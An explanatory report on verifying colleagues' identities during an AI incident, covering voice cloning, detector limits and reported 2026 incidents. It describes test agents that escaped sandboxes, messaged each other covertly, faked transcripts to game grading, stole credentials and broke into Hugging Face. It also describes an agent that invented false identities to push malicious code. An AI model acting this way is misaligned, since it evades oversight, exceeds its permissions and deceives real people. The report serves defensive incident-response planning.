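# Authenticating colleagues during an AI incident when messages and voices may be faked

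## What has to be checked when a colleague gives an instruction during an incident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system does something its operators did not intend and need to stop, such as reaching computers outside the environment they gave it. Responders, the people who contain and investigate the incident, seldom sit in one room, so they act on instructions they receive from each other by phone, chat and email. Authentication means establishing that a message or voice comes from the person it claims to come from. Security teams have always needed it because human intruders lie about who they are. In an AI incident, the system that responders are trying to stop may also be able to write in a colleague's style or clone a colleague's voice from recordings.

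In a hypothetical case, a phone call wakes an on-call engineer at an AI laboratory at 02:00. Four hours earlier, his colleagues shut down a research model and cut its machines off from the network because it had begun to act outside its task. The caller, who sounds like the research director, says the shutdown was a mistake that is ruining an important evaluation, and tells him to restore network access now. During the call, the same instruction appears in the team's chat under the director's name. The chat message adds little confirmation if someone faking the call could also post in the chat.

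### Five questions in one

The engineer will probably ask himself whether it is really her. That combines five questions: whether a person is speaking at all, whether that person is the director, whether she is acting freely and using her own devices, whether she is authorized to give this order, and whether the order is current and unaltered. A check that answers one of these can leave the others unanswered. The following cases are also invented, and each has only one thing wrong.

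Suppose the director has a software assistant that she allows to post in her name. Overnight it picks up an alert about the failing evaluation and sends the order to restore access. The account is hers, the assistant runs on her laptop, she gave it the power to issue such orders, and the message is a minute old. No person decided anything. (Strictly, if nobody is speaking then the director isn't speaking either, so this failure never comes entirely alone. But every check on her account and her laptop would come out right.)

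Suppose instead that the caller is the director's deputy, who is also authorized to restore access. He uses her name and a clone of her voice because he expects less argument that way. The caller is human, under no pressure and authorized to give the order, and the order is current, but he is not the person he claims to be.

The director herself may also call because somebody is threatening her. Her voice, phone and authority are all genuine, so she will pass an identity check. Malware on her laptop could also send the order through a session she opened, without anyone threatening her. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes one defence against such malware, called "authentication intent". The user has to do something, such as press a button, to confirm that she means to sign in, so that malware cannot do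 it without her knowledge. This does not protect against threats, because she can be forced to press the button.

The caller may also pass every other check but lack the authority to order the reconnection. The laboratory's plan gives that authority to the incident commander, the person who directs the response, and tonight that is someone else.

Finally, the director may have given exactly this order, in writing and with a digital signature, three weeks ago after a different shutdown, and someone may have sent it again at 02:00. NIST calls this a replay attack, in which someone reuses captured messages to pose as their sender, and its entry on digital signatures warns that a signature does not protect against replay. A signature protects a text against alteration and ties it to the signer's key, but it does not show that the order is still current.

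In the case of the director who lacks the power to give the instruction, the failure is one of authorisation, which means establishing that this person may give this instruction. Proving her identity does not establish that. NIST also distinguishes authentication from authorisation. It defines authentication as proving control of the password, key or device tied to an account, and authorising as a decision to grant access. That definition of authentication is narrower than what the engineer needs. Control of the director's laptop is evidence that he is dealing with her, but the malicious software shows that something else can control it.

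An instruction can satisfy all five questions and still be based on false information. The real director may be speaking freely, within her powers and at this moment, but believe a forged report that the model is harmless. Checking her won't reveal the forgery, so somebody has to check the report too.

### Who may order what

Whether the director may give the order depends on how the laboratory has organised its response. The current US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published to replace its 2012 guide. It covers cybersecurity in general, but its definition of an incident includes violations of an organisation's security policies, and a model breaking out of its permitted environment would usually be such a violation.

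They divide the response into three functions: Detect, Respond and Recover. In Detect, staff find and analyse signs of trouble until someone can declare an incident. Respond includes containment, which keeps the incident from spreading, for instance by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. It also includes eradication, which removes whatever let the intruder in or would let them stay. In Recover, staff restore systems to normal operation and confirm that they work.

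Suppose a caller asks an engineer to undo containment and start recovery. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations apply set criteria before recovery begins, and that everyone with recovery duties know which authorisations each part of the plan requires. The engineer can therefore ask whether the team has met the criteria and who signed off, which are checks that don't depend on whose voice it is. Staff have more freedom during containment. Nelson and colleagues recommend letting incident handlers, the staff who do the technical work, choose and carry out containment actions themselves, and suggest automating some of them. They also expect a policy that states which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, although senior leaders may keep the decision for actions as drastic as shutting down a critical service.

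Nelson and colleagues only suggest that organisations consider naming an "incident lead". Technology companies are more specific about who is in charge. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes a system modelled on the Incident Command System, which US emergency services use. A commander assigns the work and holds every role not yet given to someone else. An operations lead works on the fault, and only the operations team changes the system. Other people handle communications and planning. On-call staff are the first to receive an alert. Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, distinguishes in its documentation between the on-call person, who responds first, and the incident commander, who runs the response. One person can do both, but Rootly advises separating the roles for serious incidents.

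Responders also have to check a colleague's role in the incident, because rank alone doesn't give someone authority over it. In *Incident Commander*, a training guide from the alerting software company PagerDuty, the commander outranks everyone on the call, including the chief executive, even if the commander is normally an intern. The guide has a script for when an executive starts overruling people. The commander asks, "Do you wish to take command?" If the executive says no, they must stop interrupting. If they say yes, they become the commander, and the outgoing commander announces the change to everyone on the call.

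This is a very good rule for authorisation. It makes clear who is in charge, and it stops the director in the scenario from bypassing the commander and instructing a sleepy engineer. But it takes authentication for granted. Followed to the letter, it would give command to an impostor with a cloned voice who answered yes. Google recommends a handover by phone or video in which the outgoing commander waits for a firm acknowledgement from the new one, and that has the same gap. The gap is understandable because both companies were writing for outages, where people on the call may be confused or overbearing but are almost always who they say they are.

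### Why incidents weaken ordinary checks

People are not especially good at spotting impostors on a normal working day. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns in which a US university sent its staff imitation phishing emails, messages that try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. Staff clicked on about 12.5% of them and reported 5.6%. During an incident, people also lose several of the things they normally rely on to spot an impostor.

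An incident leaves engineers little time to check instructions. PagerDuty teaches incident commanders that a wrong decision is better than no decision. That is sensible when a service is down and every option is bad, but an impostor would also want the engineer to believe it. The evidence that pressure works on people is mixed. Hydari and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that appeals to authority and urgency can raise compliance, but the effect varies with the population and the workplace. The studies reviewed in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) indicate that live phone conversation gives people less time to reflect and makes them more likely to comply. However, *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) reports that fraudulent calls succeeded only 6.6% of the time, mostly because participants distrusted them, and that authority was the least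 persuasive appeal tested. That result is encouraging about cold calls, though it is much weaker evidence about a call in a voice the engineer knows, concerning an incident he knows is real.

The hour also matters, because people think and decide less well for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies disagree on whether it passes within minutes or lasts up to two hours, and that it tends to be worse for people woken by a call between about 03:00 and 05:00. The paper's proposals for on-call staff include double-checking critical tasks, aloud and against a checklist.

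Being woken at night does not impair every kind of judgement, though. In *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 104 people to a phone call in the afternoon or one that woke them between 02:30 and 04:00, then gave them estimation and bargaining tasks. The night group was much sleepier (5.25 against 3.21 on a seven-point scale) and reported making less effort, but was no more prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. The same paper cites an older experiment in which junior officers woken for a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions than a daytime group. Judging a strange order is probably closer to the officers' task than to estimating a number, but nobody in either experiment had to decide whether a caller was genuine.

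Responders also have a lot on their minds. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, found in two online experiments that people detected phishing emails less accurately when another task put more load on their memory. The experiments had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Parker (2025) in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*. A one-line reminder that some messages might be phishing offset part of the loss in accuracy. Such a reminder is easy to give, and there is no obvious reason why a commander couldn't read out a similar one at the start of a call. Nobody in those experiments was answering a phone, though, so how well it would work on calls is a guess.

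Familiarity also helps less than usual. Nelson and colleagues point out that responders now include contractors, cloud providers and law enforcement, perhaps spread around the world, and that recovery often takes weeks or months. Command will pass between shifts and offices many times during recovery, so an engineer can easily end up taking orders from someone he has never met and whose real voice he could not tell from a fake.

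The tools used to check an instruction may also be unavailable. Most organisations run an identity provider, a central service through which staff sign in to email, chat and other services. Nelson and colleagues list redeploying the main authentication platform among the procedures an organisation may need urgently in an emergency. During the redeployment, a name beside a chat message is weak evidence of who sent it. Google gives an everyday example of the same dependence. Most of its teams keep their incident notes in Google Docs, but the engineers responsible for Google Docs keep theirs somewhere else.

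Unusual requests are also harder to notice during an incident. Normally, an engineer would be suspicious of a call asking them to disable accounts, change passwords or take down a critical service, but these are ordinary steps in a response. The director's request to restore access seems plausible too, since somebody will eventually have to give that order.

### False acceptance and false rejection

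Any check can go wrong in two ways. False acceptance is believing an impostor, and false rejection is turning away the genuine person. Making a given check stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Designers of automated checks can set a numerical limit on the errors they will tolerate. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that NIST has tightened the false match rate it allows for biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The engineer at 02:00 has no such limit to work from, and rejecting a genuine colleague may have much more serious consequences than a fingerprint reader rejecting its owner, who can try again.

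False rejections also add up, because most instructions in an incident are real. Suppose responders receive 200 instructions, one of them false, and use a check that catches 90% of impostors and wrongly refuses 5% of genuine colleagues. They should expect to refuse about eleven instructions, ten of them from real colleagues. After the first few false rejections, they will be tempted to stop checking.

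How much harm a refusal does depends on the order. Suppose the real director rings at 02:00 to say that the model has regained network access, and orders the engineer to cut it off. He has heard about cloned voices, so he refuses until he can reach a second colleague, at 02:40. The model stays connected for those forty minutes. It would have had the same forty minutes if he had obeyed an impostor's order to reconnect it at 02:00 and a colleague had noticed at 02:40. Nelson and colleagues warn that when a team delays containment on purpose to watch an intruder, the intruder may gain further access or compromise other systems. The same can happen when a team delays out of caution.

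The response to an unfinished check has to depend on the order, because the harm from rejecting a genuine order or obeying a false one varies. Wrongly refusing to restore a model's access often loses no more than a night's evaluation, and the rejected director will call again, whereas a false reconnection may go unnoticed until morning. Wrongly refusing a stop order may be worse, because a model that is already active may do more in forty minutes than one that has only just been reconnected. Stopping is not always safe either, since a false order to shut down the monitoring can do great harm.

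## Have AI systems been in a position to impersonate the people responding to them?

The 02:00 phone call is invented, but in July 2026 AI agents held much of what they would have needed to fake the chat message that came with it. Models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took access tokens for the messaging platform its staff use. An access token lets whoever holds it act as a given user or program without a password. With a suitable token, an agent could have posted in a team's chat under a colleague's name. OpenAI has published a detailed account of the incident and does not report that any agent did this.

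### The intrusion into Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can break into software. Each agent was a copy of a model that worked through a task by itself using software tools. It ran in a sandbox meant to keep it off the internet and away from other systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products so that it could measure the most the models could do. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

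METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate had learned to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to find out how the test would be marked so that they could cheat. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

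OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. On 26 June agents made themselves administrators of the package store, and the next day a monitoring tool detected unusual traffic. Responders traced the traffic to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The store crashed under the load on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the public internet.

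Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to autonomous AI agents but could not name the model. It later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and by the next day the two companies had matched their evidence and found they were probably dealing with the same incident. Until then Hugging Face's responders did not know whose model was involved, so they could not ask its developer whether it could, for example, imitate a voice.

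### What the agents held at Hugging Face

On the evening of Saturday 11 July, the agents extracted a key to Hugging Face's corporate VPN, the private connection staff use to reach internal systems. Within an hour they had confirmed that a user-level token for the messaging platform, which acts as a person, worked. By 16:28 UTC on Sunday they had also confirmed an application-level token, which acts as a program, such as a bot that posts alerts. According to OpenAI's timeline, they then held every type of token the platform uses. Late on Sunday they used the VPN key to connect a hijacked outside machine to the company's network.

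OpenAI does not say whose tokens these were or what permissions they carried, so it is unclear what the agents could have done in the chat. Some tokens only allow reading. OpenAI writes that the research model "accessed" the messaging platform, which could mean anything from checking that a token worked to reading private channels. It does not report that an agent read or posted a message there. METR's findings include nothing about staff chat either, but this is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the extent of the compromise was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI. Hugging Face's July notice lists stolen credentials in general terms and does not mention chat.

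Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July, and its notice dates the detection only to "earlier this week". If its staff were already discussing the intrusion in chat before they revoked the tokens, an agent with permission to read the chat could have followed the discussion. The notice does not make clear whether staff discussed the intrusion while the agents still had access, or for how long.

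The agents don't seem to have been looking for staff to deceive. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and found only rare and weak signs of intent to fool people. The agents put far more effort into fooling the automated marking. METR did much of this searching with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and acknowledges that it could have missed stronger examples.

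A few of the cases it did find come close to impersonation. One agent wanted access to a restricted dataset and had several stolen Hugging Face credentials. It picked one whose account looked established, because that made the request more likely to succeed. Another used stolen access to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories, and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". Any developer who saw it would have taken it for a colleague's routine test. Nobody merged it. A third found working email credentials on the hijacked machine and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. When it proposed this to the other agents, one vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the email was never sent.

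The agents also had trouble authenticating each other. On 13 July one of them admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Another pointed out that anyone could post under any name. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day METR counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents with published keys. At least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but nothing tied the first key to the agent that claimed it. Human responders who set up a new channel during an incident would have the same difficulty.

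### What the agents held inside OpenAI

On 13 July, agents at OpenAI forged an administrator credential that the package store accepted. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and also made themselves administrators. A package store administrator can change what other people's machines download, but cannot post in staff chat. Agents had already put their own software into the store under a trusted name, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

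The credentials for the monitoring tool are more worrying for anyone running a response. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security-monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. At 14:43, by OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys for its cloud systems. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. The agents therefore held credentials for the tool that had flagged their activity for almost three hours before responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, or explain what the credentials would have allowed. In the worst case, someone with a sensor's credentials might be able to send false readings in its name. Responders might then act on a false alert, or wrongly conclude from a lack of alerts that nothing was happening.

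METR found that agents had faked results in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so that the record showed one command when another had run. All the fakes it found were small tests aimed at the automated grading. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded results that were already false. In that case, someone reconstructing an incident from those logs could still be misled.

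METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, so this description of the events of 19 July relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI did bring in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

### The agent that invented people

The clearest case of an AI system posing as people comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

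Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent.

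An agent's use of several identities at once matters for incident response because people under pressure look for a second opinion. If three contributors say a change is fine, a maintainer may feel that he has checked it. In this case, one agent controlled all of the invented contributors. An engineer who hears an order from one colleague and sees two others agree in chat could be misled in the same way.

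AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when it saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then, other agents had found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, along with its instructions for reusing them. OpenAI's agents also got materials for forging credentials from earlier agents. The identities an agent has collected can therefore still be used after it is shut down, so responders have to revoke them separately.

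AISI attaches several caveats to its findings. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination the public does not get. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI is also not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

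That last caveat affects what one can predict from the case, because an agent that took the maintainer for a character in an exercise might behave differently towards someone it knew to be real. The maintainer received the same messages either way. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

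### A stranger, a colleague or a colleague's account

These incidents involve different kinds of impersonation, and a response team needs different defences against each.

An AI system can invent a person without any stolen access, and AISI has observed this. A team whose members all know each other can ignore strangers, but a serious incident brings in outsiders the team has never met, and an invented engineer from the cloud provider would fit in quite well among them.

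Posing as a known colleague means using that person's name, style or voice without access to their account, as with the director's cloned voice on the phone. AISI, OpenAI and METR don't describe any agent doing this. Human fraudsters have done it with AI tools, which shows that the tools can fool some people, but not that a model would do it unprompted during an incident.

AI agents have used real people's accounts, though not against responders. OpenAI's agents acted on Hugging Face's platform with its users' credentials, and the agent that chose an established-looking account was using the holder's reputation to influence a decision. However, the dataset's owner probably did not know the account's holder. These reports do not describe an agent writing to a person's colleagues from that person's account, which is what the engineer at 02:00 would have to worry about.

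In July, one group of agents held credentials for staff chat but, as far as OpenAI reports, did not pose as staff. An agent elsewhere posed as people without holding any such credentials. It would be unwise to assume that no agent will do both, because nothing technical prevents a model that invents contributors from using a stolen token when it has one.

### Four levels of adversary

How much an adversary can fake depends mainly on what access it has, and four levels of access are enough for most planning. The descriptions below are inferred from what each kind of access normally allows. An adversary can move up a level within a day, so a team's initial assessment may soon be out of date. Hugging Face's systems first leaked internal data to the agents at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the agents had a working chat token by 21:06 the same day.

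At level 1 the adversary has whatever is on the open internet, such as public recordings, conference talks, staff names and job titles. It can imitate a colleague's voice on the phone, write in their style from an outside email address and invent people to back up its story. It cannot post from the colleague's chat account or answer calls to the colleague's real number, and it has to guess what the team has said in private. AISI's agent worked at about this level and, as far as AISI describes, used only text.

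At level 2, the adversary has stolen chat tokens. Depending on their permissions, it can post as the people whose tokens it holds, or as the bot that announces alerts. Reading the chat may be more useful to it than posting, because the incident channel shows who is in command, who has just gone to bed, what the team calls the affected machines and which decision is still open. An adversary calling in a cloned voice is much more convincing with these details than with only what it learned from a conference talk. If the engineer asks the director in chat whether she really made the call, the adversary can answer yes and perhaps delete the exchange before she sees it. The agents at Hugging Face held the tokens for this level, though, as described above, the tokens' permissions are uncertain.

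Level 3 is control of the identity provider, the central sign-in service. The adversary no longer needs a particular person's token, because it can sign in as almost anyone. It can send email from real company accounts, join a video meeting under the director's name, create an account for an employee who does not exist and lock real staff out. It may also be able to edit the staff directory, in which case an engineer who hangs up and calls back on the listed number could reach the adversary. A number written down beforehand would be safer. On 11 July the agents found an access token for Hugging Face's identity provider, but OpenAI does not report that they used it. One token would also not normally give them control of the provider unless it belonged to an administrator.

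At level 4 the adversary controls the responders' own laptops and phones. It can send messages from the director's real device and use any signing key that the device applies without her involvement. Encrypted messaging does not help, because the device decrypts the messages to display them. The adversary can also hide a genuine warning from the person receiving an order, or show him a confirmation that nobody sent. If it controls only one responder's laptop, a second device or a conversation in person still gives independent evidence. Neither OpenAI nor AISI reports that agents reached a responder's laptop or phone. OpenAI describes its agents taking over only servers and sandboxes.

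## Can people or software tell a cloned voice from a real one?

An adversary at level 1 has only the open internet, but can still clone the director's voice if she has ever given a recorded talk. Neither the engineer listening to the call nor a detector on the phone line would reliably catch the clone. In recent experiments, listeners mistook about 30% to 70% of computer-made voices for human ones. Detectors that score above 90% in the laboratory sometimes do little better than guessing on recordings from real use.

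### How cloning works

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes the three main parts of text-to-speech systems that clone voices. A speaker encoder turns a recording into a numerical summary of the voice, typically a few hundred numbers that are similar for different recordings of the same person. An acoustic model uses this summary to predict how a given text should sound in that voice, and a waveform generator turns the prediction into audio. Many newer systems don't use a separate summary. They take a few seconds of the person's speech as a prompt and continue in the same voice, much as a chatbot continues a text, so they can copy a new voice without further training.

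Voice conversion starts from live speech instead of text. The first part of the system, like speech recognition, keeps the words and discards as much of the speaker's voice as it can. The rest produces the same words in the target's voice, so a fraudster can talk normally while the person on the other end hears the director's voice. This only works in conversation if the delay is short. King reports delays of 50 and 71 milliseconds for two recent systems and considers 50 low enough for two people to talk.

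An AI system has no voice of its own to convert, so it has to work out what the engineer said, compose an answer and then speak it. *Alania-2* (2026) reports that its Turkish text-to-speech system starts producing audio after 83 to 114 milliseconds. Composing a good answer to an unexpected question probably takes longer. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), participants judged whether speakers in a dialogue were human, and every automated system passed as human less than half the time, the worst in 7% of cases. That study appeared in February, so it is a weak guide to what a model could do now. An adversary can also avoid having to answer questions by leaving a voicemail, or by giving the order and hanging up.

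A few seconds of recorded speech are enough for a recognisable copy. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the clone's similarity to the speaker levelled off once the sample reached about 4 seconds. With *Alania-2*, the similarity score rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but the speech broke down with a minute or more. Background noise in the sample made that system skip between 29% and 49% of the words, so half a minute of a conference talk recorded with a good microphone would probably produce a better clone than a long recording from a café. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, suggests at least 30 minutes of material, according to Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, though its instant service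 works from much less.

An adversary can clone a voice without using a commercial service, which might notice the misuse and block it. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-cloning model that anyone can download and run in real time on a laptop or smartphone. An agent that had taken over an outside machine, as the agents did in July, could probably run a similar model there.

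King notes that a clone made from a few seconds of audio captures the physical character of a voice but not the speaker's accent or habits of speech. One well-known system that works from a 3-second sample could not reproduce Scottish accents in its developers' demonstrations. A colleague with an unusual accent may therefore be harder to clone, at least from a short clip.

Software can also replace a caller's face on live video. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) cites some studies in which people were barely better than chance at spotting fake videos of someone talking, and a large study of political speeches in which accuracy was 80% or more. Video gives detectors something extra to check, because the lips and the sound may not match. Writing style is weaker evidence of identity than voice or video, because a language model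 can imitate a colleague from a handful of messages, and an adversary who can read the team's chat has hundreds. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were worse at recognising fabricated speeches from a transcript than from audio or video.

### What listeners can hear

Barrington and colleagues also ran two experiments. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service, using each speaker's answers to just two prompts. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices were artificial. The median listener judged a real clip and a clone of that speaker's voice to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two real people with similar voices.

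In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would have given 50%. The clips lasted about five seconds on average. Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which is a modest reason to keep a suspicious caller talking.

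Newer work suggests that people are less sure about who is speaking than the first experiment implies. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners heard a clone and a real recording as different people in 41% of responses. But they also heard two real recordings of the same person as different people for 31% of pairs recorded on different occasions. When the two real clips came from one recording, the figure fell to 9%. The speakers in Barrington and colleagues' study recorded all their clips for one collection, using the same software, which may be why listeners matched them so easily. A phone call at 02:00 is more like the pairs from different occasions, so a voice that sounds slightly wrong is weak evidence of a clone.

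People's suspicion of real voices may also be growing. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems, and compared the results with the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. For fakes from commercial services, accuracy was only 61.3%. Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust genuine speech more. That is plausible, but they also changed the collections their clips came from, and the newer genuine clips may have sounded odder. Half the clips in the game were fake and the players knew to listen for fakes, so people on an ordinary working day would probably reject fewer genuine voices. A responder who has just heard a warning about clones may react more like the players.

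In some experiments, listeners could not usefully tell cloned voices from real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked 50 people to judge 40 real voices and 40 clones. They called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, a difference small enough to be chance. In a follow-up with 50 other people, the figures were 70% and 72%. However, the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, and listeners in other studies say they rely on breathing and pauses.

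Expertise doesn't clearly solve the problem either. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) gave a listening test to two forensic voice examiners, who compare voices for criminal cases. In Czech, the language of their casework, one classified every genuine sentence correctly but missed most of the sentences that ElevenLabs had generated in full. The other caught all of those but called most of the genuine sentences synthetic. Neither was highly certain when wrong. Two people are too few to generalise from, but their results show how an average score can hide strong tendencies to accept fake voices or reject real ones.

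Training helps a little at best. Players in Müller and Choong's game got feedback after every answer and scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, though some of that gain may come from weaker players quitting. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate. Being mentally busy may impair people's ability to spot cloned voices less than their ability to spot phishing emails. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders and found no general loss of accuracy. However, an incident is much more demanding than that task.

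### Does knowing the speaker help?

Most listeners in these experiments were strangers to the speakers. In VIPBench, for example, they failed to name the first speaker in 78% of trials. The engineer may have worked with the director for years, and Lavan and colleagues caution that personally familiar voices may be harder to fake.

There is some evidence that people who know a voice notice a difference when it is cloned. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy and competent than the recordings, or at best equal, while 47 strangers tended to prefer the clones. But these were only ratings, and a listener who finds a friend's voice slightly less pleasant than usual may still believe it is the friend.

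Two studies used voices the listeners knew, which is closer to the engineer's problem, and their results are discouraging. Gohsen and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor familiar to the listeners, who identified the clone correctly in only 37% of cases. They could also answer "no idea", so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing, but it hardly suggests that familiarity protects people. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports a study of seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice that appeared to come from the other's number, and the combination was highly persuasive. The study had only 14 participants, and because it used the cloned voice and the familiar number together, it cannot show how much of the effect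 came from the voice.

Knowing a colleague's voice could even make the engineer easier to fool. Tang and Groh point to earlier research in which people who knew a speaker were less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two different people. This normally helps, for example when a friend has a cold, but it might also lead the engineer to blame a clone's flaws on tiredness or a bad line. Nobody seems to have tested this with colleagues during an incident. On present evidence, recognising a colleague's voice should not be enough to authorise anything important.

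### Detectors outside the laboratory

Detection software extracts measurements from a recording and classifies them as more like real or more like generated speech. According to King, today's detectors mostly pick up small traces that the waveform generator leaves in the sound, many of which people cannot hear. This can work very well on familiar kinds of fake. On the clips from Müller and Choong's game, their own detector was right 94.5% of the time, over 20 percentage points better than the players. It had trained partly on public data, though, and most of the fakes came from public research collections, so some of them may have been familiar. (Müller also has an affiliation with Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.)

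Detectors perform worse on fakes from outside the laboratory. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 study of detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard laboratory test set but had an equal error rate above 50% on outside recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags, and random guessing would score 50%.

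*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024, many of them on social media. The best commercial audio detector was 89% accurate, according to a review of other groups' tests in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a detector developer's paper. That figure is probably too high, because the benchmark's creators think their method of labelling the audio clips made the commercial products look better. The same review describes a 2026 test on social-media fakes in 14 languages, in which eleven academic detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50%.

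Phone calls also make detection harder, because compression removes some of the traces that detectors look for. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a simple detector on speech that had passed through telephone and internet compression. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. The error rate of a version that used only four especially robust measurements rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but the two versions had nearly the same error rate after compression.

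Newer forms of compression may harm detection even more. Some use neural networks to shrink the audio and rebuild it at the other end, and many cloning systems generate sound with the same kind of network, so a genuine call can carry the traces of a fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports moderate losses from conventional formats such as MP3 and severe ones from neural compression. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that two neural formats at low data rates mainly made genuine speech harder to recognize. For a response team, that would mean more colleagues with poor connections being wrongly rejected.

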